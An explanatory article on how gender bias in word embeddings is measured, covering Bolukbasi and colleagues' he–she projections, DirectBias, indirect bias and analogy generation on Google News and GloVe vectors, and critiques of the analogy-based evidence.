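# Measuring gender bias in word embeddings: the Bolukbasi and Caliskan metrics and their results on GloVe

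## What is a word embedding, and what would gender bias in one mean?

A word embedding is a table that gives every word in a vocabulary one fixed list of numbers, called its vector. A program computes the vectors from a large body of text, using only information about which words occur near each other, so words with similar surroundings get similar vectors. Embeddings of this kind were a standard part of software for web search, document classification and sentiment analysis from about 2013 until large language models overtook them.

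In the summer of 2016, two research groups independently reported that widely used embeddings carry gender stereotypes. In July, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, scored words by their position along a line from "he" to "she" in the vector space. In August, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, adapted the Implicit Association Test, a psychological experiment that infers associations from how fast people sort words, to word vectors. The revised paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan), appeared in *Science* in April 2017 and describes the Bolukbasi paper as concurrent and complementary work. Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge a 2015 online piece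 by Schmidt, who had already found gender bias in embeddings and proposed a way to remove it.

### From words to vectors

The simplest way to store a word in a computer is as its position in a list. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) point out in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* that this treats words as "atomic units", so the entries for "nurse" and "doctor" are no more alike than those for "nurse" and "gravel". An embedding replaces the list position with a point in a space that typically has 300 dimensions. A word's position relative to other words matters, but no single dimension has an assigned meaning.

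The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The dot product is the sum of the products of matching entries. For the two-dimensional vectors (1, 0) and (3, 4), the dot product is 3, the lengths are 1 and 5, and the cosine is 0.6. Doubling either vector doesn't change the cosine, because it depends only on direction. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for a right angle, to 1 for the same direction. If every vector has length 1, as in the Bolukbasi paper, the cosine equals the dot product.

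An example in the documentation for Google's *word2vec* software gives an idea of typical values. The nearest words to "france" are "spain" at 0.68, "belgium" at 0.67 and "netherlands" at 0.65, with "germany" further down at 0.56. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues concede that such numbers have no intuitive interpretation, so both groups rely on comparisons, such as whether "nurse" is closer to "she" than to "he".

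Differences between vectors also carry information. Mikolov and colleagues reported that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result closest to the vector for "queen". This suggests that many male words differ from their female counterparts by roughly the same vector.

In a table with only one vector per word, all the senses of a word share that vector. "Man" can mean a male person or humanity in general, and it is also an exclamation and a verb ("man the station"). This is one reason both groups average over several gendered words instead of relying on a single pair.

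### How training turns text into vectors

Word2vec, which Mikolov's team at Google published in 2013, works by prediction and has two variants. The continuous bag-of-words model (CBOW) averages the vectors of the words around a gap and uses the average to predict the missing word. Skip-gram predicts the neighbours from the word in the middle. After each guess, the program adjusts the vectors slightly to make the right answer more probable.

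Computing a probability for every word in a vocabulary of millions at each step would be too slow. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) avoids this with negative sampling, in which the program only has to distinguish the word that occurred from a few words drawn at random. Two words that occur in the same contexts are repeatedly trained on the same prediction task, so their vectors become similar.

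Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, started from the counts themselves. Their motivating example is the pair "ice" and "steam". In a corpus of 6 billion tokens (a token is one occurrence of a word or punctuation mark), the probability of finding "solid" near "ice" is 8.9 times the probability of finding it near "steam". For "gas" the ratio is 0.085. For "water", which goes with both, and "fashion", which goes with neither, it is close to 1. The ratio picks out what separates the two words and cancels what they share. To build this into the vectors, GloVe minimises a weighted sum of squared errors:

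$$J=\sum_{i,j=1}^{V} f(X_{ij})\left(w_i^{\top}\tilde{w}_j+b_i+\tilde{b}_j-\log X_{ij}\right)^2$$

- $V$ is the number of words in the vocabulary, so the sum runs over every pair of words $i$ and $j$.
- $X_{ij}$ counts how often word $j$ occurs near word $i$. Pennington and colleagues normally looked ten words to each side, and a word $d$ places away added only $1/d$ to the count.
- $w_i$ is the vector of word $i$, and $\tilde{w}_j$ is a second vector that word $j$ has in its role as a neighbour. $w_i^{\top}\tilde{w}_j$ is their dot product.
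- $b_i$ and $\tilde{b}_j$ are single numbers, one per word for each role, that absorb how common the word is overall. Engineers call them bias terms, a sense of "bias" that has nothing to do with prejudice.
- $f$ is a weight, equal to $(X_{ij}/100)^{3/4}$ for counts below 100 and to 1 from there on. Rare pairs count for little, and pairs that never occur together drop out.

Training GloVe adjusts the vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors, plus a constant for each word, approaches the logarithm of how often the words occur together. The published vector for each word is the sum of the two vectors learned for it.

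The formula also shows how a stereotype could get into the geometry. Take any neighbouring word $k$, write out the fit once for "she" and once for "he", and subtract:

$$(w_{she}-w_{he})^{\top}\tilde{w}_k\approx\log\frac{X_{she,k}}{X_{he,k}}-(b_{she}-b_{he})$$

The difference between the vectors for "she" and "he" encodes how much more often each nearby word appears around "she" than around "he". This is only a guide to the published vectors, because the equation uses two separate vectors for each word, while the published table lists their sum.

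Pennington and colleagues showed that prediction and counting draw on the same information. Grouping skip-gram's predictions by word pair shows that its total error depends on the text only through the counts $X_{ij}$. The derivation doesn't cover CBOW, but CBOW also learns only from which words occur together.

### The two pre-trained embeddings

Training on billions of words takes effort, so most people downloaded finished vectors. Two sets matter here.

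| | word2vec on Google News | GloVe on Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | about 100 billion words of news | 840 billion tokens of web pages |
| Entries | 3 million words and phrases | 2.2 million case-sensitive words |
| Dimensions | 300 | 300 |
| Training method | CBOW with negative sampling | weighted least squares on log counts |
| Main embedding of | Bolukbasi and colleagues | Caliskan and colleagues |

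People were confused about how the Google News vectors were trained, because the accompanying paper is mostly about skip-gram. Cultural Cartography, a site that hosts a copy of the vectors, quotes Mikolov as saying that the team used CBOW, with three random words for each real one, and that training took about nine hours.

Bolukbasi and colleagues chose the Google vectors because they were popular, and remark that one might have hoped for little gender bias in text written largely by professional journalists. For their main analysis, they took the 50,000 most frequent of the 3 million entries and kept only short lower-case words and phrases, which left 26,377. Caliskan and colleagues chose the largest GloVe release because it has vectors even for fairly uncommon first names. They used it unmodified so that nobody could suspect them of tuning the vectors to get a result. Each group also tried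 its measure on the kind of embedding the other group used, so the two methods can be compared.

Before training the Google News vectors, Mikolov's team searched the text for words that occur together far more often than their separate frequencies would predict, such as "New York Times", and made each phrase a single entry. The GloVe table, trained on Common Crawl, has no phrases and so has no entry for "computer programmer". *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings* (McGovern, 2021) mistakenly attributes to GloVe the well-known completion of "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker", which Bolukbasi and colleagues got from the Google News vectors.

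Embeddings like these are now called static because a word has the same vector wherever it appears, whereas large language models compute a new vector for a word in each sentence. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, argue that static embeddings remain useful where data or computing power is scarce and where researchers want a model they can inspect. The Stanford NLP Group, which distributes GloVe, released the paper's retrained vectors in July 2025. One set was trained on Wikipedia and newswire (11.9 billion tokens), and the other on 220 billion tokens of web pages, books and Reddit posts.

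The vectors were retrained mainly because the 2014 set was out of date and had no entry for words such as "covid". In the 300-dimensional Wikipedia-and-newswire version, accuracy on a standard set of analogies barely changed, from 71.7% to 71.8%, while the correlation with human similarity ratings on one benchmark fell from 0.37 to 0.34. Software that finds names in recent news did better with the new vectors. Cosine similarity still tracks meaning only loosely in the new vectors. In the web-trained set, the ten word pairs whose cosine similarity differed most from human ratings were all opposites with similar vectors, such as "agree" and "argue", presumably because opposites appear in much the same sentences.

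Carlson and colleagues did not test for gender bias, so their report does not show whether the new vectors carry the same stereotypes as the old ones. They also admit that the 2014 release lacks careful records of which data versions were used and how they were processed. This makes it hard to trace a bias in the old vectors to particular text.

### Gendered by definition and gendered by stereotype

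A queen is a woman by definition, so a good embedding should place "queen" closer to "woman" than to "man". The definitions of "nurse" and "engineer" don't mention gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues base their whole approach on this distinction between gender-specific and gender-neutral words. In their account, an embedding shows bias when "nurse" is closer to "woman" than to "man". Closeness to "woman" alone is not a sign of bias, because nurses and women are both people.

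Someone has to decide which words are gender-specific and which are neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues searched dictionary definitions for words such as "female", "man" and "sister", then reviewed the results by hand and kept 218 words as gender-specific. When in doubt, they called a word neutral. For instance, they counted clothing as neutral even though the dictionary describes a vest as a men's undergarment. To cover all 3 million entries in the embedding, they fitted a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into classes, which expanded the list to 6,449 words. Its accuracy was about 95% with both classes weighted equally, but its F-score, which combines misses and false alarms among the rare gender-specific words, was only 0.63 out of 1.

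They say the choice of words is partly subjective, and the list shows it. It includes "beard", although they note that some women have beards, as well as "ballerina", "barbershop", "feminism" and "deer". When they asked crowd workers for words associated with men by definition, they gave "menswear" as an example, which seems to conflict with their own rule about clothing. These choices matter little for "nurse" or "engineer", but they do matter for a summary score over a long list of supposedly neutral words, because misclassifying a word will make its definition look like bias, or the reverse.

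### What the two groups mean by bias

Bolukbasi and colleagues define a bias as an association between a gender-neutral word and one gender, and a stereotype as a bias that is widely held among a group of people. They asked their American crowd workers to rate stereotypes rather than biases, reasoning that people agree more about the stereotypes of their culture and may be more comfortable discussing those than their own views.

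Caliskan and colleagues use "bias" as it is used in machine learning, to mean any prior information, which they call "a necessary prerequisite for intelligent action". Judging flowers to be more pleasant than insects is a harmless bias in this sense. They call a bias "stereotyped" when it derives from aspects of human culture known to lead to harmful behaviour, and reserve "prejudiced" for actions taken on the basis of such biases. The 2016 draft used "prejudice" for the harmful biases themselves, so quotations from the two versions sometimes use different terms.

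Suppose the vector for "nurse" lies closer to "she" than to "he". Both groups would call this a bias, Bolukbasi because the definition of a nurse is gender-neutral and Caliskan because any learned regularity counts as one. Only Caliskan would call the closeness of "queen" to "she" a bias. If a program for screening job applications used these vectors and ranked women higher for nursing posts as a result, Caliskan would call the ranking prejudiced.

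The choice of words reflects a disagreement about remedies. If bias is a departure from neutrality, one can hope to find it in the geometry of the embedding and subtract it, as Bolukbasi and colleagues do. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues held that prejudice differs from other bias only in its bad consequences, so no purely algorithmic procedure can eliminate it, and someone has to bring in knowledge of the society concerned.

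### Why not simply count?

Even though the vectors come from counts, simply counting how often "nurse" appears next to "male" and next to "female" would be misleading, as Bolukbasi and colleagues explain. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", and "female quarterback" is far more frequent than "male quarterback". Going by the counts, nursing would be a more male occupation than playing quarterback. Writers mention gender when it is unexpected and leave it out when they think it is obvious, an instance of what Gordon and Van Durme called reporting bias.

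An embedding is less exposed to this because the cosine between two words depends on the whole range of neighbours each word has, not only on how often the two appear side by side. "Nurse" can share many neighbours with female words even if hardly anyone writes "female nurse", and in the Google News vectors it is closer to "female" than to "male". Compression into 300 numbers seems to help too. Caliskan and colleagues cite earlier pilot work in which raw co-occurrence probabilities gave much weaker results, although that work concerned free associations, not the implicit ones they wanted to measure.

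Bolukbasi and colleagues claim only that embeddings may avoid reporting bias in some cases, and their own vectors contain a probable exception. On the line that separates female from male words, "female" falls on the female side, as expected, but so does "male", though not as far. Their first guess at the cause is the frequency of phrases such as "male nurse".

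## How do Bolukbasi and colleagues measure gender with a direction?

Bolukbasi and colleagues measure a word's gender by where it lies on a line from "she" to "he". They first used only those two words to see which occupations lean towards each gender. They then combined ten such pairs into a single gender direction and used it to define two scores. DirectBias measures how far supposedly neutral words lean towards either gender, and indirect bias measures how much gender contributes to the similarity between two words.

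### Projecting occupations on the he–she difference

Bolukbasi and colleagues first divide every vector by its length, so that all have length 1. Otherwise words with long vectors would tend to get extreme scores, and length may have little to do with gender. A vector's length can depend on how often the word occurs in the training text, according to *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a research note by Britain's financial regulator, the FCA.

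The next step is to subtract the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" and scale the difference to length 1 as well. The dot product of a word's vector with this scaled difference is the word's projection. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, an earlier workshop paper, write it out as

$$p(w)=\vec{w}\cdot\frac{\overrightarrow{he}-\overrightarrow{she}}{\|\overrightarrow{he}-\overrightarrow{she}\|}$$

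A positive value means the word is closer to "he", and a negative value means it is closer to "she". The main paper subtracts in the opposite order, which only flips the sign.

Suppose an embedding had two dimensions and contained these four words:

- he = (0.6, 0.8)
- she = (−0.6, 0.8)
- nurse = (−0.28, 0.96)
- engineer = (0.28, 0.96)

All four vectors already have length 1. Subtracting "she" from "he" gives (1.2, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. The projection of "nurse" is then −0.28 × 1 + 0.96 × 0 = −0.28, and the projection of "engineer" is 0.28. The second coordinate, which represents everything about the words except gender in this example, doesn't affect the projections.

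Comparing cosines gives the same result. "Nurse" has a cosine of 0.936 with "she" and 0.6 with "he", a gap of 0.336. Dividing this gap by the length of the unscaled difference, 1.2, gives 0.28. A projection is therefore the gap between the two cosines divided by a fixed length. It is zero for any word equally close to "he" and "she", whether the word is very close to both or to neither.

In the Google News vectors, the occupations furthest towards "she" were homemaker, nurse, receptionist, librarian and socialite, and those furthest towards "he" were maestro, skipper, protégé, philosopher and captain. Bolukbasi and colleagues left out words such as "businesswoman", whose spelling shows the gender. But they kept "maestro" and "protégé", which are masculine forms in Italian and French, so the positions of these words may partly reflect definition rather than stereotype.

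They chose "he" and "she" because both words are frequent and have few other meanings. The same pair seeded their search for analogies. "Man" and "woman" gave similar but noisier results in the workshop paper. The calculation works for any two words. On the line from "minorities" to "whites", the occupations nearest "minorities" were butler, footballer, socialite and crooner, while those nearest "whites" included parliamentarian, advocate and deputy.

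### Ten pairs instead of one

Even "he" and "she" have quirks, so Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for other pairs whose definitions differ mainly in gender. To test ten candidates, they asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to list words that are female or male by definition and others that are female or male by stereotype. The questionnaire gave examples, such as "queen" for definition and "sewing" and "football" for stereotype. For each category, they kept the 50 female and 50 male words that workers suggested most often.

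With each pair, Bolukbasi and colleagues classified a word as female if its vector was closer to the pair's female member than to the male one, and as male otherwise. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Base pair | Words gendered by definition | Words gendered by stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| she–he | 92% | 89% |
| her–his | 84% | 87% |
| woman–man | 90% | 83% |
| Mary–John | 75% | 87% |
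| herself–himself | 93% | 89% |
| daughter–son | 93% | 91% |
| mother–father | 91% | 85% |
| gal–guy | 85% | 85% |
| girl–boy | 90% | 86% |
| female–male | 84% | 75% |

Most pairs did slightly better on definitions than on stereotypes. "Mary" and "John" were the clear exception, perhaps because the vectors for first names mostly reflect what writers say about people with those names. "Female" and "male" did worst on stereotypes, which fits the suspicion that phrases such as "male nurse" distort the vector for "male".

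These accuracies are high, but the task was easy. The crowd had picked the words for being strongly gendered, and the classifier could only answer "female" or "male". The test shows that each pair gives roughly the right direction, but not that a small projection for a word like "accountant" means anything.

If gender worked as neatly in the vectors as in the king and queen example, all ten differences would be parallel. Bolukbasi and colleagues caricature this hope by writing "grandmother" as "wise" plus "gal" and "grandfather" as "wise" plus "guy", so that subtracting one from the other leaves just "gal" minus "guy". They give three reasons why real vectors don't behave this way:

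- Each pair has biases of its own. "Babysit" is much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", and the gap is larger than for other pairs.
- Words have other meanings. One can grandfather a regulation, but nobody grandmothers one.
- Any finite text contains random variation in how often words occur together.

To extract what the pairs have in common, they used principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Write $d_i$ for the difference between the two words of pair $i$. The gender direction $g$ is the vector of length 1 that overlaps most with the ten differences taken together:

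$$g=\underset{\|u\|=1}{\arg\max}\;\sum_{i=1}^{10}(d_i\cdot u)^2$$

Bolukbasi and colleagues describe this step loosely, and a reader who followed the description literally could get the wrong direction. They describe computing the principal components of the ten differences, but standard software first subtracts the average of the vectors, which in this case removes what the pairs share.

For example, the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) both point mostly along the first axis. Subtracting their average, (1, 0), leaves (0, 0.2) and (0, −0.2), so the software would return the second axis, along which the two differ. The formula above instead gives a sum of 2 for the first axis and 0.08 for the second, so the result is the first axis, which accounts for 96% of the total.

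The programmers of Responsibly, a Python library that reimplements the method, call the paper's wording a mistake. They point out that Bolukbasi's team first subtract the midpoint of each pair in the released code. Every pair then contributes two opposite vectors, which average to zero, so the shared part remains. The general formula in the paper's section on debiasing agrees with the code. Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, also keep the shared part, by including each difference in both directions.

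### Is one direction enough?

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the first component explained most of the variance among their ten pairs, about 60% on the FCA's reading. For comparison, they ran the same analysis on ten random vectors, and the variance explained fell slowly and evenly from one component to the next. Ten random vectors in 300 dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so each component explains roughly a tenth of the variance. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) made a similar comparison with random word pairs and with pairs of one gendered and one random word, and its results also suggested roughly one important gender direction.

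Later figures are lower. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) found that the first component explains about 48% of the variance, the first five nearly 80% and the first ten over 93%. The FCA chose its own word pairs for gender and five other characteristics and tested them on six embeddings, including the Google News vectors. Apart from some directions in GPT-2, an early language model, no direction explained more than 40% of the variance. The Responsibly software stops with an error if a direction explains less than 50%, so it would reject nearly all of the FCA's directions.

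The evidence suggests that $g$ is the dominant gender direction, but not a complete one. It captures 48% of the variation among gendered pairs, so any score based on $g$ misses more than half. The choice of pairs also affects the direction, because a couple of unusual pairs can dominate the component. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) illustrates this with BERT, another early language model.

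A word at zero on the he–she line is exactly as close to "he" as to "she". Because $g$ is a compromise between ten pairs, a word at zero on $g$ can still be closer to one member of any particular pair.

### DirectBias: an average over neutral words

To score a whole embedding, Bolukbasi and colleagues start from a set $N$ of words that should be neutral for the application in question. They then average the size of the words' overlap with $g$:

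$$\text{DirectBias}_c=\frac{|\cos(w_1,g)|^c+|\cos(w_2,g)|^c+\dots+|\cos(w_n,g)|^c}{n}$$

Here $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the vectors of the $n$ words in the set $N$. The vertical bars remove the cosine's sign, so that female and male leanings can't cancel out. In the two-dimensional example, if $g$ is (1, 0) and $N$ contains "nurse" and "engineer", the signed average of −0.28 and 0.28 is zero, which would make the embedding look neutral. DirectBias with $c=1$ is instead (0.28 + 0.28)/2 = 0.28. However, the score doesn't show which way the words lean. An embedding in which every occupation leaned male by 0.28 would score the same.

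The exponent $c$ sets how strict the measure is. With $c=0$, a word scores 0 if it has exactly zero overlap and 1 otherwise. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest this for uses such as college admissions, where even a slight preference by gender would be unacceptable. Hardly any vector of 300 decimal numbers has an overlap of exactly zero, so an untreated embedding would almost always score 1. With $c=1$, the score is the average overlap. Larger values give more weight to strongly gendered words, since squaring shrinks 0.1 to 0.01 but 0.5 only to 0.25. The measure treats common and rare words equally, although Bolukbasi and colleagues mention weighting by frequency as a natural extension.

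Bolukbasi and colleagues report a DirectBias of 0.08 with $c=1$ for 327 occupations in the Google News vectors. They take this as confirmation that many occupation words have a "substantial component along the gender direction". The Responsibly library gives 0.073 for the same embedding with its default settings, so the figure is reproducible to within about 10%.

A cosine of 0.08 corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees, when 90 degrees would mean no overlap. If word vectors pointed evenly in all directions, chance alone would give them an average absolute cosine of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$ with an arbitrary direction in $d$ dimensions, which is 0.046 for 300 dimensions. Real word vectors are less evenly spread, so this is only a rough baseline, but the reported 0.08 is less than twice as high. The paper gives no baseline of this kind. Its list of extreme occupations is much better evidence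 of stereotyping than the average, because nurses and receptionists would not end up at one end and captains and financiers at the other by chance.

DirectBias and its chance baseline both fall as the number of dimensions rises. Mirzaev and colleagues trained skip-gram vectors of different sizes on the same 23,000 Wikipedia articles and found that the score approached zero as they added dimensions. The average similarity of randomly chosen words also fell, so they attribute the decline to how cosines behave in high-dimensional spaces rather than to less bias. In many of their comparisons, the number of dimensions affected the score more than the choice of text did. The ranking of professions was less sensitive, and became fairly stable from 128 dimensions upwards. The score of 0.08 therefore should not be read as an absolute amount of bias or compared with the score of a 100-dimensional embedding.

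### Indirect bias and the softball example

Two words can also be similar because both are associated with the same gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this indirect bias. They adapt the term from research on discrimination, where a rule that doesn't mention sex can still disadvantage women by relying on something that correlates with sex. DirectBias can't detect indirect bias because it compares words only with the gender direction, not with each other.

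Their measure splits each word vector $w$ into the part along the gender direction, $w_g=(w\cdot g)\,g$, and the remainder, $w_\perp=w-w_g$. It then compares the similarity of two words $w$ and $v$ before and after taking the gender part away:

$$\beta(w,v)=\frac{w\cdot v-\dfrac{w_\perp\cdot v_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|\,\|v_\perp\|}}{w\cdot v}$$

The first term in the numerator is the original cosine, because the vectors have length 1. The second is the cosine after removing the gender component from both vectors. If the two cosines were 0.12 and 0.04, $\beta$ would be 0.08/0.12, or 67%, meaning that removing the gender component would reduce the similarity by two thirds.

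$\beta$ can also be negative. In the two-dimensional example, "nurse" and "engineer" have a cosine of 0.843. Without the gender part, both become (0, 0.96), their cosine rises to 1, and $\beta$ is (0.843 − 1)/0.843, about −19%. The negative value means that the gender part made the two words less similar. They become identical without it only because the example has no other dimensions in which the jobs could differ.

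For a realistic case, Bolukbasi and colleagues projected all their occupations on the difference between "softball" and "football". The five nearest the softball end were pitcher, bookkeeper, receptionist, registered nurse and waitress. They then computed $\beta$ between each occupation and "softball":

| Occupation | Share of its similarity to "softball" due to gender |
|---|---|
| pitcher | −1% |
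| bookkeeper | 20% |
| receptionist | 67% |
| registered nurse | 29% |
| waitress | 35% |

Gender explains almost none of the similarity between "pitcher" and "softball", which makes sense because a pitcher plays softball. Receptionists have no obvious connection with the sport, and two thirds of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" comes from both words leaning female. Gender explains only 2% of the similarity between "footballer" and "football", compared with 31% for "businessman" and 42% for "maestro".

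"Waitress" and "businessman" are awkward examples because both are on the paper's own list of words that are gendered by definition. "Receptionist" is a better example because it is not on that list. The percentages also don't show how similar the words were to begin with, so 67% of a very small similarity may matter less than 20% of a large one. $\beta$ counts only the part of the similarity that lies along $g$ as gender. If "bookkeeper" and "softball" share female associations that the ten base pairs missed, these count towards the other 80%. Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true share of a similarity that is due to gender, so the percentages can't be checked.

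### Do the projections match what people think?

An occupation's projection could be large without matching any stereotype that people hold, so Bolukbasi and colleagues had ten workers in the United States judge whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. Each occupation received a whole-number score from 0 to 10, but the paper doesn't explain how they turned the three possible answers into that score.

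They compared these ratings with the projections on the simple she–he line, not with $g$. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of items in two lists, was 0.51. It would be 1 if the two orders were identical and about 0 if they were unrelated.

Bolukbasi and colleagues call this a strong correlation, though "moderate" would be more usual. Chance does not plausibly explain it, because two unrelated orderings of around 300 occupations would rarely produce a correlation above 0.12. The embedding orders jobs somewhat as Americans do, even though its only information about stereotypes came from news text.

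The correlation is too weak to make a single occupation's projection a reliable guide to what people think, especially if the projection is near zero. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, a Spearman correlation of 0.51 would mean that the projections and the crowd's ratings give the same answer about which of two randomly chosen occupations is more female in about two cases out of three, compared with one in two by chance.

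Part of the mismatch may come from the crowd ratings. Each occupation received only ten votes, and a scale with eleven steps produces many ties, so even a perfect measure of stereotypes would not have reached a correlation of 1. The projections on the Google News vectors correlated much more strongly with projections on GloVe vectors, at 0.81, which suggests that random noise in the embedding is not the main reason for the gap.

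A different measure of embedding bias correlated more strongly with the crowd's scores. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) reused the scores and found that they accounted for 66% of the variance in embedding bias ($r^2=0.66$), while the actual proportions of women and men in the occupations accounted for 41%. Squaring the rank correlation of 0.51 gives only 26%, although that is not quite the same statistic. Beliefs about jobs are correlated with the make-up of the workforce, so a correlation with the crowd's scores can't by itself show which of the two the vectors reflect.

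*When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs About People?* (2020), which uses the same ratings for 287 occupations, distinguishes between whether an embedding reproduces people's beliefs across a whole set of occupations and whether it matches their belief about a specific one. The correlation of 0.51 measures only the match across the whole set.

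## What do analogies such as "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" show?

Analogies made the bias in word embeddings famous, but a single analogy is weak evidence for it. The program that completes "man is to doctor as woman is to" excludes the three words in the question from its search, so it couldn't return "doctor" even if the vectors contained no stereotypes. This problem affects Bolukbasi and colleagues' second method much less, because that method generates pairs of words from "she" and "he" alone.

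### How a program completes an analogy

To complete "man is to doctor as woman is to X", a program uses the same arithmetic that leads from "king" to "queen". It looks for the word whose vector has the highest cosine with "doctor" minus "man" plus "woman":

$$X=\underset{x\,\notin\,\{man,\,doctor,\,woman\}}{\arg\max}\;\cos(x,\;doctor-man+woman)$$

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, called this method 3CosAdd. They showed that if all vectors have length 1, it chooses the word with the highest value of

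$$\cos(x,doctor)+\cos(x,woman)-\cos(x,man)$$

The first term measures how similar a word is to "doctor". The other two terms give the word's cosine with "woman" minus its cosine with "man", which is proportional to its projection on the line between those two words. 3CosAdd therefore adds a gender score to a similarity score, and either score can determine which word ranks first. When Levy and Goldberg asked for the word that is to Baghdad as England is to London, they got "Mosul" instead of "Iraq". "Mosul" ranked first because it is so similar to "Baghdad", even though it is a city.

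The condition under "arg max" excludes the words in the question. Mikolov and colleagues used this rule in 2013 for a test of 8,869 semantic and 10,675 syntactic questions, such as which word is to "small" as "biggest" is to "big". The right answer in that test is never a word from the question, so the rule never excludes it. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain in an appendix that without the rule, the closest word is often one from the question.

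### Generating pairs from "she" and "he"

With 3CosAdd, someone has to choose "doctor" before the program can return "nurse". Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to find analogies without choosing an occupation first, so their generator takes only "she" and "he" and scores every pair of words $x$ and $y$ in the vocabulary:

$$S(x,y)=\begin{cases}\cos(she-he,\;x-y)&\text{if }\|x-y\|\le 1\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

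A pair scores high if the difference between its two vectors is nearly parallel to the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he". The pair's vectors must also be at most 1 apart. For vectors of length 1, this means a cosine of at least 0.5. Two unrelated vectors at right angles are about 1.41 apart, which is too far to qualify.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that without the distance limit, the generator's best partner for almost any word would be "her", because "her" is so feminine. Levy and Goldberg had already tested a solver that compares only directions. It correctly answered 14.5% of the questions in Mikolov's test, compared with 62.7% for 3CosAdd on the same vectors. For "man is to woman as king is to", they expected such a method to find female words, but not necessarily royal ones.

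The score is closely related to the projections described earlier. If $p(x)$ is a word's projection on the she–he line, with positive values towards "she", then

$$\cos(she-he,\;x-y)=\frac{p(x)-p(y)}{\|x-y\|}$$

The analogy generator selects word pairs whose gender difference is large relative to their overall difference. Near-synonyms with a small gender difference can therefore score as high as words with a much larger one, which may be why the results include "giggle" and "chuckle". Both words in a pair could lean female, as long as one leans further than the other.

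### What the crowd made of the pairs

Bolukbasi and colleagues asked American crowd workers whether each of the 150 highest-scoring pairs from the Google News vectors made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. Ten workers judged each pair. According to the paper, at least five of the ten called 72 pairs gender-appropriate, such as "queen" and "king", and at least five called 29 stereotypical. All ten saw a stereotype in "midwife" and "doctor", and nine did in "sewing" and "carpentry".

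The second number doesn't match the votes listed in the paper's appendix, where 29 pairs have at least six votes for "stereotypical" and 38 have at least five. The share of stereotypical pairs is therefore 19% with a cutoff of six votes, or 25% with a cutoff of five.

The instructions may also have influenced some of the votes. They included "doctor : man :: nurse : woman" as an example of a stereotype, and the workers then rated pairs such as "nurse"/"surgeon" and "registered nurse"/"physician". The example can't explain the votes on "softball"/"baseball" or "interior designer"/"architect", pairs that were each called stereotypical by eight workers.

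An earlier, larger experiment had similar results. For their workshop paper, Bolukbasi and colleagues collected ratings of 1,000 generated pairs and found that 21% of the individual judgments were "stereotypical" and 32% "nonsensical". All ten workers saw a stereotype in "surgeon" and "nurse", "Hummer" and "minivan", and "alcoholism" and "eating disorders". For 505 of the pairs, no worker saw a stereotype. These included first names such as "Jon" and "Heidi" and odd pairs such as "sausages" and "buns".

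The generator clearly finds stereotypes that people recognise, without being given any. The percentages are harder to interpret, because the generator always returns its 150 best pairs, however weakly gendered the embedding is. The papers also don't report how many stereotypes workers would see in pairs generated from two words unrelated to gender.

### Why the answer could not be "doctor"

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020), in *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, object that people have treated a rule in the software as a property of the vectors. If a program can't return "doctor", they argue, it is unfair to call the embedding biased for not returning it. They changed the software to allow the words in the question and ran 3CosAdd on the Google News vectors again:

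| Question | Question words excluded | Question words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to | gynecologist | doctor |
| he is to doctor as she is to | nurse | doctor |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to | homemaker | computer programmer |

Even with the rule in place, "man is to doctor as woman is to" doesn't give "nurse" on these vectors. Replacing "man" and "woman" with "he" and "she" does, and Bolukbasi and colleagues also report "nurse" for "father" and "mother".

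The answer "gynecologist" is also hard to interpret because the question doesn't specify the relation. In the 2019 version of their paper, Nissim and colleagues point out that the ten best answers include several medical professions whose patients are all women, such as "obstetrician". The solver may be completing "a doctor for women" instead of "a doctor who is a woman". It returns "veterinarian" for "man is to doctor as dog is to what?"

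Most people would complete "he is to actor as she is to" with "actress". "He is to doctor as she is to" has no such fixed answer, except perhaps "doctor" itself. Nissim and colleagues conclude that if "doctor" is the unbiased answer and the software excludes it, people shouldn't ask the question.

But the answers in the right-hand column don't show that the vectors are fair. When 3CosAdd is allowed to answer with a word from the question, it also completes "man is to king as woman is to" with "king" instead of "queen". Its accuracy on Mikolov's test falls from 0.74 to 0.21 because it keeps repeating words from the question. It would probably answer "doctor" whether or not the embedding contained a stereotype.

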